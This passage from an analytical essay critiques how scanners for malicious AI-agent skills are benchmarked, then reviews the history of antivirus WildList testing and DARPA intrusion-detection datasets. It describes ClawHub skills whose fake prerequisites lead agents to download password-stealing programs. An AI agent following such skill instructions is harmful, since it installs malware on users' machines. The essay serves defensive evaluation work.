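VirusTotal's actual recall outside the wild set is 7.2%, so it must also do worse on generated skills with the same behaviour label. The difference is very large for malware delivery. Guo and colleagues report 73.3% recall on that behaviour across the full benchmark, or about 608 of 829 skills. Since 605 of those are wild, VirusTotal caught only about three of the 220 generated ones. Even if all 27 test-suite skills were malware delivery, it would have caught no more than about 22 of the 247 outside the wild set.

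The reverse calculation uses VirusTotal's recalls from outside the wild set, about 1% on malware delivery and 8% on everything else. With those recalls, moving to the wild mix of behaviours would lower its overall recall to about 2%. The mix therefore explains most of the gap when the calculation uses the wild recalls but none of it when it uses the others. The behaviour label is a poor guide to what VirusTotal detects, since it detects almost all of the 605 malware-delivery skills in the wild set but only about 7% of the other 3,335 skills.

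Correcting the score by reweighting behaviours would treat in-the-wild and generated malware-delivery skills as interchangeable, but VirusTotal's results differ between the two.

### Signatures written after disclosure

Guo and colleagues think VirusTotal does well because wild malware-delivery skills contain recognisable programs, download scripts and known malicious packages. This is hard to reconcile with their account of AI-Infra-Guard, where they describe the wild skills as containing little more than a short file. Evidence from VirusTotal itself suggests that timing was also a large factor.

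VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2 February 2026) describes an account with at least 314 malicious skills on ClawHub. One of them, presented as a tool for Yahoo Finance, told Windows users to download and run a program called openclaw-agent.exe. It led macOS users to a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. No antivirus engine flagged the skill, which contained almost no code. Several engines flagged the Windows program and 16 flagged the macOS one, but both were stored elsewhere.

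In the wild part of MalSkillBench, the fake prerequisite is often a variant of openclaw-agent, so the set probably includes skills from this campaign or close copies. Yet when Guo and colleagues ran their test, VirusTotal flagged 605 of 609 malware-delivery skills, most likely because antivirus companies had by then added signatures (patterns that identify known malicious files) for the skills themselves. In *ClawHavoc*, an analysis of a mass upload to ClawHub, the antivirus company Antiy announced that its engine could now detect the attack. The wild set is also weighted towards attacks that makers of detectors already knew, because Guo and colleagues searched from public reports, many of them by security companies.

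Guo and colleagues probably counted only the verdicts of VirusTotal's engines, since they list it as a scan with many engines. If they also counted Code Insight, a VirusTotal service in which a language model reads the whole skill, new signatures would not be needed to explain the high recall on wild skills. Code Insight did recognise the Yahoo Finance skill as malicious in February. However, a language model that recognised nearly all the wild malware-delivery skills would be unlikely to miss about 217 of 220 generated ones.

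The evidence for later signatures is still indirect, and the report of zero detections covers only one skill. Comparing the engines' verdicts on each wild skill at first submission with their verdicts at the time of the benchmark would test the explanation. If the early verdicts were mostly clean, 87.9% would measure how well VirusTotal recognises attacks after security companies have studied them. That ability is useful for catching re-uploads, which attackers on ClawHub produce in bulk, but the figure would be weak evidence of how well VirusTotal detects the first upload of a new campaign.

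The generated skills, by contrast, put a signature scanner at a disadvantage because no antivirus company could have seen them before. Some may also contact addresses with no record of malicious use, which reputation checks would not flag. VirusTotal's 7.2% may therefore be closer to its performance on a new attack, although real attackers might reuse known programs or servers more often than the generator did.

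Snyk's scanner may have benefited similarly. The company published its own analysis of malicious ClawHub skills, so its developers had probably seen some of the wild set's campaigns before the test. Guo and colleagues instead credit the scanner's checks of declared dependencies and installation steps, which the fake prerequisites exploit. Both explanations could be true, since studying a campaign would teach developers to add such checks.

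Neither VirusTotal figure measures an antivirus product's recall on someone's computer. In *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?*, VirusTotal advises against using its service for antivirus tests, partly because desktop products can add behavioural analysis and a firewall. A product whose engine doesn't flag the Yahoo Finance skill might still block openclaw-agent.exe when the agent downloads it.

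### Copies from the same campaigns

Two accounts published 569 of the 703 wild skills. The usual measure of this concentration is 1 / Σp², where p is each account's share of the skills. Its value is at most 1 / (2 × 0.405²) ≈ 3, which assumes the two accounts published equal numbers. The wild set contains skills from 50 accounts, but it is at least as concentrated as a set split equally among about three.

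Repeated texts probably raise VirusTotal's score. The overlap Wang and colleagues found between collections suggests that 507 of the wild skills repeat another skill's instruction file. If VirusTotal flagged all 507, counting each text once would lower its score from 87.9% to 57% (111 of 196). This estimate is rough because nobody has published which of the repeated skills VirusTotal missed. But nearly all the wild skills it missed fall outside malware delivery, so it probably caught the repeats.

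Removing copied skills from the test set could raise or lower AI-Infra-Guard's recall. The 165 malware-delivery skills it missed might be many separate failures or a few templates that the attackers copied dozens of times. If they are copies, removing the duplicates would raise its recall and might move it back above VirusTotal. Publishing recall by account or by distinct text would show which is true.

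### False alarms and the wild ranking

The wild set has no harmless skills of its own, so ranking scanners on it alone can favor one that flags everything. Guo and colleagues separately tested eleven tools made for other purposes. One of them, the prompt-injection detector Attention Tracker, flagged every malicious skill and all 4,000 harmless ones, so it would rank first by recall on the wild set.

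The other repurposed tools did little better. OSSGadget, which inspects software packages, caught 97.3% of malicious skills but raised 3,587 false alarms. Llama Guard 3, a content filter, caught only 12.9%, with 6 false alarms. Combining a package scanner with a prompt-injection defence did not help, because counting a skill as malicious when either tool flagged it included the false alarms of both, and requiring both to flag it usually cut recall to a few percent.

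Guo and colleagues call this a structural limit, because package scanners look for malicious code and prompt-injection defences for malicious text. But they tested the models at default settings, and a detector that flags everything at one threshold might separate some malicious skills from benign ones at another.

A simple way to include false alarms is to subtract the false-positive rate from recall. Using the same 4,000 harmless skills for both tests gives:

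| Recall minus false-positive rate | Full benchmark | Wild skills |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | 75 points | about 73 points |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 71 points | 58 points |
| Cisco, with language model | 56 points | 62 points |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 27 points | 75 points |
| VirusTotal | 21 points | 88 points |

On this measure, VirusTotal moves from last to first and eight of the ten pairs reverse, for a tau of −0.6. The claim that the rankings are almost opposite is therefore much more accurate when false alarms count than for recall alone.

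VirusTotal's lead on this measure depends on its low count of four false alarms, which is probably due in part to its role in screening the harmless skills. OpenClaw, the project that runs the registry, says it blocks any skill that VirusTotal marks as malicious and puts a warning on suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues found that VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the ClawHub skills that the registry had judged clean, compared with 0.1% of the harmless skills in MalSkillBench. With a false-positive rate of 4.4%, VirusTotal's wild score would fall from 88 to about 84 points, still the highest of the five.

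*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), which collected scan results from several registries, reports a much higher figure for early 2026, when VirusTotal had flagged 36.2% of the 12,213 ClawHub skills with a result. By the end of May, it flagged 7.75% of the registry in Koc and colleagues' data. New uploads may explain part of the fall, but the two figures may also describe different detectors that share a name. ClawHub's approval process relies on Code Insight, while Koc and colleagues describe VirusTotal's evidence as the verdicts of about seventy antivirus engines. A version that flags a third of a registry could have both much higher recall on generated attacks and far more false alarms than the one in MalSkillBench, so it isn't safe to combine the recall of one version with the false-positive rate of the other.

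### Cisco's scanner on other test sets

MalSkillBench is not the only test in which a scanner's score depends heavily on the setup. Three groups of researchers ran Cisco's scanner without a language model:

| Test | Malicious skills | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 839 | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | 3,944 | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 80 | 91% | 55% |

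The attacks are only one reason for this range. Wang and colleagues gave the scanner just the main instruction file and counted only findings it rated high or critical. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) counted the scanner's alerts and chose a threshold on separate development data. In the table, the false-positive rate rises with recall, as expected if the threshold explains part of the difference.

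The benefit of adding a language model also varies. On MalSkillBench, it raises the scanner's recall from 35.6% to 92.7%. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, the version with a language model has lower recall (85%) and a higher false-positive rate (67%) than the version without one. The difference in recall is only five skills out of 80, too few to show that the language model makes detection worse, but the test also does not show the large improvement seen on MalSkillBench.

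Wang and colleagues also found that a scanner called SkillFortify had lower recall and a lower overall score when they removed SkillFortifyBench, a related set of synthetic skills, from the test data. They do not treat this as evidence that the scanner had memorised the examples, since it may suit the kind of attack that the set contains. Synthetic samples can thus favour a detector familiar with that kind of attack, just as publicly reported campaigns can favour an antivirus engine.

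### How far scanners disagree on a live registry

Changing the mix of attacks in a test set can change how scanners rank only if the scanners catch different attacks, and scan results from the ClawHub registry suggest that they often do. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on the latest public versions of 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of the skills, and ClawHub's rule-based scanner flagged 6.57%. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that judges whether a skill's instructions and permissions are risky, flagged 48.71%. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and 468 were flagged by all three.

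Koc and colleagues emphasise that no two scanners overlap on more than 10.4% of the skills that either flags. For pairs that include SkillSpector, this is weaker evidence that the scanners disagree than it seems. SkillSpector and VirusTotal overlap on 9.4%, but the overlap could have been only 16% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, because VirusTotal flags far fewer skills than SkillSpector.

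VirusTotal and the rule-based scanner are a better comparison because they flag similar numbers of skills. Both flag 586 of the 9,073 skills that at least one of them flags, or 6.5%. If their flags were unrelated, both would still flag about 340 of the same skills, so their agreement is above chance but low.

Part of the disagreement is about what deserves a warning. SkillSpector gave its maximum risk score to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files using the user's existing login. The registry labeled the skill clean because it openly describes what it does. The warning is a false positive if the goal is to detect malicious authors, but it may still help someone decide whether to install the skill.

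The registry labeled only 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of them (72.8%) and SkillSpector 14 (6.8%). These percentages are not a reliable measure of recall, because the registry's verdicts come from a language model that is given the scanners' results, so VirusTotal's flags may have influenced the labels. The malicious category is also broader than malware. It includes a browser tool that openly advertises ways around bot detection, which could harm websites without harming the person who installs it. Koc and colleagues rightly present the data as a study of disagreement, not a ranking.

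Agreement between scanners does not show which skills are malicious either. Holzbauer and colleagues ran five scanners on 27,111 skills from another registry, Skills.sh, and all five flagged only 33 of them. They also sampled 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had flagged, and used a language model to compare each skill with the software project around it. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

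That figure probably underestimates how many were malicious, because an attacker can build a convincing project around a harmful skill. Two reviewers examined 18 projects from the flagged group and judged all of them benign. With a sample this small, the true share of malicious projects could still be as high as about 15%.

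## Antivirus testing: viruses in circulation against laboratory collections

Antivirus reviewers once ranked products by how many viruses they detected in large collections, known in the industry as zoos. A zoo held whatever viruses the tester could obtain, most of which existed only in such collections. In *What is Wild?*, Gordon put the number of known viruses in 1997 at more than 10,000 and thought most had little chance of spreading. A product could therefore rank first in a zoo test while missing a virus that was infecting office computers.

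Zoo viruses differ from synthetic samples in that their authors didn't write them for a test. But with either kind of test set, the mix of attacks may not resemble the mix that users meet.

### The WildList and the VB100 certificate

Gordon traces the phrase "in the wild" to Dave Chess of IBM, who used it informally in 1990 or 1991 for viruses in real incidents. Early tests by Virus Bulletin, a British magazine about computer viruses, included an "in the wild" set based on the reports the magazine received and on researchers' opinions about which viruses were spreading. In 1993 the virus researcher Joe Wells extended the idea to other countries with the WildList.

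Wells asked antivirus researchers around the world which viruses they had seen in real infections. Viruses reported by two or more researchers entered the main part of the list, and the rest went into a supplement, which certifiers generally ignored. Requiring a second report guarded against mistakes and against companies reporting a rare virus because only their own product could detect it. Anyone reporting a virus for the first time also had to send a sample. The WildList Organization, which grew out of Wells's project, checked the samples and shared them with antivirus companies and testers. By 2007, this collection, WildCore, had become the de facto standard for measuring antivirus products, according to *The wild WildList* (Landesman, 2007).

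Virus Bulletin introduced its VB100 certificate in 1998. Under the older rules in Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Procedures*, to earn the certificate a product had to detect every sample that the WildList Organization classed as in the wild and raise no false alarms on a collection of clean files.

The WildList included only viruses that people had encountered, but tests based on it still gave every virus the same weight. A product that missed one virus on a list of 250 scored 99.6%, whether that virus caused a fifth of all infections or almost none. Gordon's ideal test would have weighted each virus by a user's chance of encountering it. She thought IBM's data made such a test possible, but considered it impractical for certifiers, who would have had to gather their own comprehensive figures.

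### Which viruses reached the list

Bontchev argued in *The WildList* (1999) that the WildList showed which viruses its reporters had received samples of, which was very different from showing which viruses were spreading. Bontchev worked for the antivirus company FRISK and was one of those reporters. His best evidence came from W97M/Groov.A, a virus that infected Word documents and sent a file to FRISK's server whenever it spread from a suitable computer. The server received several hundred thousand files. Assuming an average of five to seven files per infected machine, Bontchev estimated that the virus had reached tens of thousands of machines, although he had received only two reports with samples.

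Users mostly contacted an antivirus company when its product failed, so viruses that products handled well could disappear from the reports. The antivirus developer Alan Solomon tested this with Cascade, an old virus that hardly anyone still reported. He released a version of his product that could not remove it, and many reports came in. This bias made the WildList a harder test than the real mix of viruses. Bontchev suspected that companies also avoided reporting viruses their current products missed, which would make the list easier. The ColdApe virus sent taunting e-mails to the editor of Virus Bulletin, who learned of hundreds of infected sites. According to the WildList Organization, none of its other reporters was reporting the virus, although many victims were customers of large antivirus companies. It is unclear which bias was stronger.

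The two-reporter rule did not guarantee two independent incidents either. FRISK's partners and distributors passed samples to one another, and several of them were WildList reporters, so one infection could produce several reports. A virus common in one region could also stay off the main list because only one reporter worked there.

By 1999 the list of viruses in circulation had 200 to 300 entries, compared with more than 43,000 known viruses. Bontchev wanted testers to use much larger collections as well, because a zoo virus, one found only in laboratory collections, could start spreading at any time. At one FRISK customer, a virus infected 3,500 workstations after somebody downloaded it from a website to test antivirus products and accidentally released it.

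Eight years later, *The WildList is dead, long live the WildList!* (2007), by Marx and Dessmann of the German testing company AV-Test, showed that the gap between the list and real malware had grown. The list accepted only programs that copy themselves, mainly viruses and worms, while criminals had largely switched to trojans, which do not spread on their own. The antivirus company Panda classed 83% of new malware in the first half of 2007 as trojans and 8% as worms. A perfect WildList score therefore did not measure recall on trojans, the largest category.

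AV-Test was receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month, while the WildList had gained an average of 13 entries a month since 1995, with a maximum of 69. Comparing these figures exaggerates how much the WildList missed, since attackers can turn one program into thousands of slightly different files, and Marx and Dessmann acknowledge that there were far fewer families than files. They still expected 100 to 1,000 new WildList entries a month. The average number of new entries a month fell from 36 in 2005 to 26 in 2006 and 20 in early 2007.

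This decline was partly real, because self-replicating malware was becoming less common, but fewer reporters were also active. Of the 84 reporters named on the May 2007 list, only 11 had sent anything. According to Marx and Dessmann's monthly figures, the average number of active reporters fell from about 18 in 2001 to 9 in the first five months of 2007, even though the list of names had grown. Reporters were volunteers who had to fill in a form by hand, and nobody could stand in for them when they were on holiday.

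### Tests on malware that companies already had

Complaints about delays in the WildList were old. Researchers discovered Concept, a virus that spread through Word documents, in July 1995, and it appeared on the list on 10 September. As Gordon pointed out, a certifier using a two-month-old list would not have required products to detect it until 10 November, when it was already spreading rapidly. By 2007, each month's list came out about 40 days after the month ended. Many testers then used a list that was three months old, to give companies time to add the samples, so some malware was five months old when the test began.

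A full score therefore measured how reliably a company added known samples to its product. VirusTotal's high recall on agent skills collected in the wild may also be largely due to signatures that companies wrote after the attacks became public. To measure protection at the time of an attack, Marx and Dessmann suggested testing an archived copy of each product from the end of the month in which reporters had seen the malware.

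Virus Bulletin ran a similar test, separate from the certificate, in which it froze a product's updates and then had the product scan malware that first appeared during the following week. In *VB100 Comparative review on Windows 2003 Server R2* (Hawes, 2011), a BitDefender product detected every WildList sample but slightly less than 90% of the malware from the week after the freeze.

In May 2007, antivirus researchers and testers discussed the WildList at a workshop in Reykjavik. Abrams (2007), in *AV industry comments on anti-malware testing*, reports that they agreed almost unanimously that the list no longer measured how well a product protects users. Abrams worked for the antivirus company Eset, and representatives of ICSA Labs, a certifier with the same parent company as the WildList, did not attend. Even so, the agreement was remarkable because the industry used WildList certificates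 in its advertising. Myles Jordan of Microsoft said that companies had clung to the list because the tests were easy to pass. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin asked why some products failed every time if the tests were so easy.

### A minimum standard or a ranking

Defenders of the WildList thought its purpose was more modest. Landesman accepted that it excluded most types of malware and could miss regional outbreaks. But criminals were selling fake antivirus programs, and a certificate based on verified samples gave ordinary users a way to recognise a genuine one. Landesman also claimed that there would be no unbiased certification without the list, which goes too far, since testers could verify samples from other sources.

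In *A commitment to quality and reliability*, Hawes (2008) described VB100 as a check on a company's competence and reliability, not a ranking of products. He said a competent antivirus company should pass regularly, because nothing on the test's list of viruses should be new to it. He thought a single pass or failure meant little and that customers should look for a steady record.

This is a reasonable defence of the list as a minimum standard. The shared samples let every company check the result, and repeated failure suggests that a company cannot keep up even with malware it already has. But nearly all competent products meet a good minimum standard, so it is a poor basis for ranking them. Bontchev had made much the same point in 1999, arguing that failing to detect the listed viruses showed that a product was bad, while detecting them all showed only that it was worth considering.

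The October 2011 test gives an idea of how much a perfect score could hide. The following three products all detected every sample on the standard WildList and raised no false alarms. Virus Bulletin also ran them on larger collections, including just over 150,000 trojans:

| Product | WildList | Worms and bots | Trojans | Trojans missed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 100% | 99.03% | 97.71% | 3,400 |
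| Avira | 100% | 99.58% | 98.93% | 1,600 |
| BitDefender | 100% | 99.62% | 99.29% | 1,100 |

AVG missed about three times as many trojans as BitDefender, a difference that the certificate could not show.

The certificate could even go to the product that detected less malware. In results from April 2011, Virus Bulletin (2011) passed F-PROT, which detected about 74% and 91% of the malware in two larger collections. Ikarus detected about 97% and 99% of the same collections but failed because it missed one WildList sample and raised three false alarms. False alarms are a legitimate reason to mark a product down, but the certificate was misleading as a ranking of detection.

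Statistics partly answer Hawes's question about the failures. NSS Labs (2009), a rival tester, counted 922 samples on the list in August 2009. If a product has a 99.9% chance of detecting each sample and its misses are independent, its chance of detecting all 922 is 0.999⁹²², or about 40%, so it would fail more often than it passed. With a 99.99% chance per sample, it would pass about 91% of the time. A long record of passes and failures would distinguish these two products, as Hawes suggested, but their recall differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point. F-PROT and Ikarus differed by more than 20 points on one of the larger collections.

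AV-Comparatives' *The “undead” WildList* gives other reasons for the failures, including software bugs, false alarms and viruses that had been on the list for a decade. It adds that some companies probably did not receive WildCore, which made the test harder for them than for their competitors. AV-Comparatives had a commercial interest in the argument because it ran tests with larger collections, but unequal access to the samples is a serious problem for a test meant to check whether companies handle shared ones.

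### The case against made-to-order malware

Antivirus researchers have long opposed making new samples for tests, an obvious alternative when a list of known malware cannot distinguish between good products. Harley (2017), in *The (testing) world turned upside down*, sets out their objections, which differ for simulated and newly created malware.

A simulated virus imitates some features of a virus but does no harm, so a product that flags it has raised a false alarm. Counting these flags as detections rewards products for false alarms, as Wells and other researchers complained in a 2000 open letter about a set of simulators called the Rosenthal Utilities. Simulators also reflect their makers' ideas of how malware behaves and how products detect it, and Harley thinks these ideas are often mistaken.

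Newly created malware raises a different objection because it is supposed to be harmful. The industry traditionally complained that making it is unethical and dangerous. Harley thinks researchers should have put more emphasis on the technical problem that a tester who generates or modifies malware cannot be sure it works. If it doesn't, a product that fails to detect it has made no mistake. Harley was also responding to newer antivirus companies that used altered malware in public demonstrations against their competitors. A company that chooses the samples, alters them and configures the rival products can influence the result in many ways. Harley's employer, ESET, was one of the established companies facing this competition.

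The technical objection that synthetic samples may not work is strong when a tester never runs them. But it is an argument for verifying all samples, including collected ones. Bontchev found three or four viruses on the WildList for which nobody could produce a working copy. Guo and colleagues addressed much of this objection by running each generated agent skill before accepting it. However, running a sample cannot show that real attackers would write anything like it, so a verified synthetic set may still have an unrealistic mix of attacks.

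Virus Bulletin also made new files from viruses on the WildList. Hawes (2011), in *VB100 Comparative review on Windows 7 Professional*, describes how the testers produced new samples of Virut, a virus whose code changes with each copy, to find out whether products could recognise the virus or were just matching files they had seen before. These samples avoided most of the uncertainty about created malware because the real virus determined how each copy looked and behaved.

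Even this kind of copying had once been controversial. Word 97 could automatically convert a virus in an older document to the new format, and some researchers thought a tester who did this had created a new virus. Gordon disagreed, because users would face the converted viruses and a certificate that didn't cover them could leave those users exposed.

### The Extended WildList and current tests

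In August 2011, the WildList Organization formally released an Extended WildList that no longer required malware to copy itself. Robert Sandilands of the security company Commtouch, one of the list's reporters, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Virus WildList gets a significant makeover and extension* that less than 1% of the malware his company received could copy itself. Virus Bulletin tried out the new list in October, when it was mainly trojans, with a few Android programs. In December, Virus Bulletin began to require full detection of the Windows malware on the list.

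Avast lost its certificate in that first test because it detected only 99.73% of the extended list, though it detected everything on the standard one. It had apparently removed detection for a handful of samples between test runs. Avast had not missed an award since 2008, and it did very well on the newest malware in the same review. The extended list covered more types of malware, but the all-or-nothing rule still gave a few samples more influence than thousands of others.

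The WildList stayed in use much longer than the Reykjavik workshop might have suggested. Virus Bulletin still used the latest edition to test 41 products for its *VB100 certification report* (2020). By then it had added a second set of recent malware, the Diversity Test. In Virus Bulletin (2019), the first two products listed scored 100.0% and 99.9% on the WildList and both scored 100.00% on the Diversity Test, so at least for those two, the second set did not make the comparison more informative.

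VB100's malware set now consists mainly of threats that Virus Bulletin has recently encountered in the wild, including both common and less common families, according to its *VB100 FAQs*. An earlier version of the rules, in *VB100 Methodology*, specified 1,000 to 2,000 malicious Windows programs and 100,000 clean files. Virus Bulletin had already stopped requiring a perfect score, and this version introduced grades from A+, for at least 99.5% recall, down to D, for at least 75%, which was the pass mark. The antivirus company Emsisoft gives the same pass mark for the last test of 2025.

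The limit on false alarms is much stricter than the one on missed malware. A product fails if it flags more than 0.05% of the clean files, or 50 in 100,000. Virus Bulletin needs such a large clean set because a test with 100 files would almost certainly find no false alarms in a product that flags one file in 10,000. It can scan this many because VB100 does not run the programs. The drawback is that the test does not cover some defences, such as monitoring a program's behaviour.

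Virus Bulletin's (2025) test plan for 2026 describes VB100 as non-comparative, and the FAQs advise against comparing products' results. A product with grade C may still stop the malware it failed to detect once that malware starts to run. Yet the FAQs say that a product with grade A+ can be expected to detect at least 99.5% of threats. That would follow only if the test set represented those threats, and the set contains just one kind of Windows program.

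Other testers try to reproduce what happens on a user's computer. In May and June 2026, AV-TEST evaluated 16 products for home users with default settings and all layers of protection, according to its *Product Review and Certification Report* (2026). The company combines newly found malware with a reference set. One test in *More cybersecurity for Windows 11 systems* used nearly 500 new samples from websites and e-mails and nearly 19,000 reference samples. Thirteen of the 15 products tested stopped every sample in both sets.

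Products with these scores may still differ in how well they stop new attacks. If a product stops every one of 500 independent samples, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/500, or 0.6%. One of the 13 products with perfect scores could therefore miss several new attacks in every thousand while another misses almost none. The much larger reference set can't show whether they differ in this way, because companies have had more time to study that malware.

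AV-Comparatives uses different sources for certification and for its main tests. Its *Certification Tests* page specifies the Real Time Threat List, a shared malware repository run by the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, a body of antivirus companies and testers. In its main series, the *Real-World Protection Tests* use default settings and include the defences that act when a program runs. Harley describes a similar division across the industry, where shared lists are useful for checking that a product meets a minimum standard, but the large independent testers generally collect their own malware to compare products.

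## Network intrusion detection: simulated attacks and missing attack types

A network intrusion detector monitors the traffic to and from an organisation's computers and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Antivirus testers can collect viruses and scan them in a laboratory, but an intrusion is a series of events mixed with other traffic on a working network. Recordings of real networks contain private messages, and a test attack could damage a network that people depend on. Researchers therefore simulated both the attacks and the ordinary traffic, and the best-known simulation influenced research in the field for more than a decade.

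### The DARPA evaluations of 1998 and 1999

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare intrusion detectors. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes the 1998 test. The researchers first considered recording real traffic, and then considered removing private information from recordings and inserting attacks. The second plan would have required checking every e-mail and file, and the inserted attacks could have left telltale traces. They instead simulated the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet.

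Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending e-mail, browsing copies of web pages and logging in to other machines. A few real computers simulated a network of thousands. Some of the e-mails were random text with the same word frequencies as a set of about 10,000 real messages.

The researchers scripted more than 300 attacks of 38 types. Each type took between a week and a month to develop, partly because they checked that it worked. Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, so that they could adjust their detectors, and then two weeks without labels. The test contained 120 attacks in four categories:

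| Category | Attacker's aim | Attacks in the test | Best recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Disrupt a computer or service | 43 | 65% |
| Probe | Find machines and their weaknesses | 17 | almost 97% |
| User to root | Turn an ordinary account into full control | 38 | about 60–70% |
| Remote to local | Get into a machine without an account | 22 | below 35% |

Small differences between detectors meant little, because the margin of error (two standard deviations) was 12 to 18 percentage points.

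Detectors did much better on attack types they had seen in the training data than on new ones. At ten false alarms a day, the best ones caught 63% to 93% of the familiar attacks, depending on the category, but missed about half of the new denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks. Almost all of them missed an attack that sent one user roughly 10,000 identical e-mails within seconds.

Yet some attacks classified as new were easy to detect because they shared detectable features with old ones. New probes resembled old probes, and new user-to-root attacks exploited different weaknesses but still ended with the attacker typing commands as the machine's administrator. One detector looked for the prompt that appears on the screen at that point.

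Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, in *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, report on the second test, which added Windows NT machines. Eight sites took part, and the researchers launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types. False alarms stayed below ten a day. Detectors that read network traffic again did best on old probes and old denial-of-service attacks.

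### McHugh's critique

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh called the evaluation a monumental undertaking but questioned most of its design. One of his criticisms was that the taxonomy sorted attacks by the attacker's goal. A detector can only use an attack's effects on traffic, and two denial-of-service attacks may have almost none in common. One might consist of a single malformed packet and another of thousands of normal ones. Recall on "denial of service" is therefore an average over unrelated problems and doesn't show a developer what to fix. McHugh suggested alternatives, such as grouping attacks by the network protocol they exploit, which would identify the traffic a detector has to examine.

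The attack mix was also unrealistic. A thesis by Kristopher Kendall, one of the evaluators, lists 114 user-to-root attacks, 34 remote-to-local, 99 denial-of-service and 64 probes across the training and test data. McHugh pointed out that probes were by far the most commonly reported attacks at the time, and therefore thought an overall detection rate based on this mix was very unlikely to match performance on a real network. At a meeting, the Lincoln Laboratory group played down the importance of the overall rate, but DARPA wanted a single number.

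The table above shows how much that number depends on the mix of attacks. A detector that matched the best result in every category, taking the top of each range, would catch about 66% of the 120 test attacks. If probes made up 90% of the attacks and the other categories kept their relative sizes, the same detector would catch about 93%.

McHugh's most serious objection was that nobody had shown that detectors would raise as many false alarms on the simulated traffic as on real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of strange but harmless data, such as broken packets and sudden floods from badly written software, and McHugh found no sign that the simulation included it. The simulation also had very little traffic, averaging between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on four days that McHugh checked, compared with about 500 for a university building with around 100 workstations. If false alarms rise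 in proportion to traffic, as McHugh expected, ten a day in the simulation would become roughly 100 to 570 a day in that building. Lippmann and colleagues themselves considered a detector with hundreds of false alarms a day almost unusable.

The simulation's targets were also predictable. Three computers received 85 of the test attacks, and participants could have learned from the training data which machines mattered. A detector that ignored the rest of the network would have had fewer false alarms. McHugh did not accuse any participant of doing this.

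McHugh quotes a warning from Stephen Moshier, who did early research on software that finds chosen words in recorded speech. Lincoln Laboratory had also built test collections for that field. Moshier had found comparisons of methods "generally invalid" because results changed from one collection to another. They became stable only when the collections were much larger.

McHugh's paper shows that the evaluators published too little evidence that their data was realistic, but not that unrealistic data changed the results. On whether it mattered, McHugh writes, "Perhaps and perhaps not."

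### Artefacts that gave attacks away

In 2003, Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan supplied some of the missing evidence in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection*. They studied anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything unusual.

One clue was "time to live", a counter in every packet that each router reduces by one. Attack packets in the simulation often arrived with a value of 126 or 253, while ordinary packets usually had 127 or 254, probably because the attacks passed through one more machine. A detector could catch many attacks by flagging the unusual values, without recognising anything harmful. Real attackers would not have left this clue, so the detector's recall would not carry over to a real network.

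Mahoney and Chan then mixed in real traffic from a university department's server. Its values were much more varied, so the clue no longer stood out. All five anomaly detectors they compared caught fewer attacks on the mixed traffic, but the reasons for the remaining detections were more plausible. The drop probably overstates the effect of artefacts, since a more varied background also makes truly unusual packets harder to notice. Still, the experiment shows that simulated traffic can make a detector appear to catch more attacks and raise fewer false alarms. Generated records of AI agents' actions can contain similar artefacts.

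### KDD Cup 99 and NSL-KDD

Most researchers encountered the DARPA data through KDD Cup 99, a data-mining competition whose organisers turned the 1998 traffic into a table. Each row describes one connection with 41 measurements and a label. This made it easy to train and test a classifier without handling network traffic, and the table became a standard benchmark, but it also had the problems of the simulated traffic.

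The conversion added a new problem, duplicate rows. A flooding attack produces thousands of nearly identical connections, which become identical rows. In *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (2009), Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues found that about 78% of the training rows and 75% of the test rows were duplicates.

Repeated rows can greatly inflate recall. Suppose a test set has 1,000 attack rows, of which 900 are copies of one flood and 100 are all different. A detector that recognises the flood and half of the other attacks has a recall of 95%. If the tester keeps only one copy of the flood, the detector catches 51 of 101 rows, or about 50%. Copies also affect training, because learning to recognise the flood reduces total errors more than learning to recognise rare attacks.

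Tavallaee and colleagues released a new version, NSL-KDD, without the repeated rows. They also selected rows partly by how many of 21 trained classifiers had mislabelled them. A lower score on NSL-KDD therefore reflects both the removal of repeated rows and the deliberate choice of harder ones. The attacks and background traffic still came from the 1998 simulation.

### Scoring datasets against MITRE ATT&CK

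Researchers have since built many other intrusion datasets, some for medical devices, vehicles or power grids. Two papers from November 2025 compare such datasets with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that also records which known groups have used each one. Its entries can serve as the cells of a taxonomy, but the two papers use very different rules for how well a dataset covers them.

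Tory and Hasan (2025), in *An Evaluation Framework for Network IDS/IPS Datasets*, start from an industry. They search ATT&CK for groups whose descriptions contain words such as "hospital" or "bank", count how often those groups use each technique, and scale the counts so that the most common technique has a weight of 1. A language model then matches each attack type in the dataset to a technique. If f(a) is the share of the dataset's attack records that belong to type a, and W(a) is the weight of the matching technique, the score is

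Σ f(a) W(a) / Σ f(a)

Attack types without a match get a weight of 0.1. The result is the average weight of an attack record. But the paper's pseudocode divides the total weight of the techniques present in the dataset by the total weight of all techniques the industry faces.

These two rules can rank datasets in opposite orders. Suppose an industry faces scanning (weight 1), phishing (0.5) and file deletion (0.5). One dataset contains only scanning, and another is 98% file deletion, 1% scanning and 1% phishing.

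| Dataset | Formula | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
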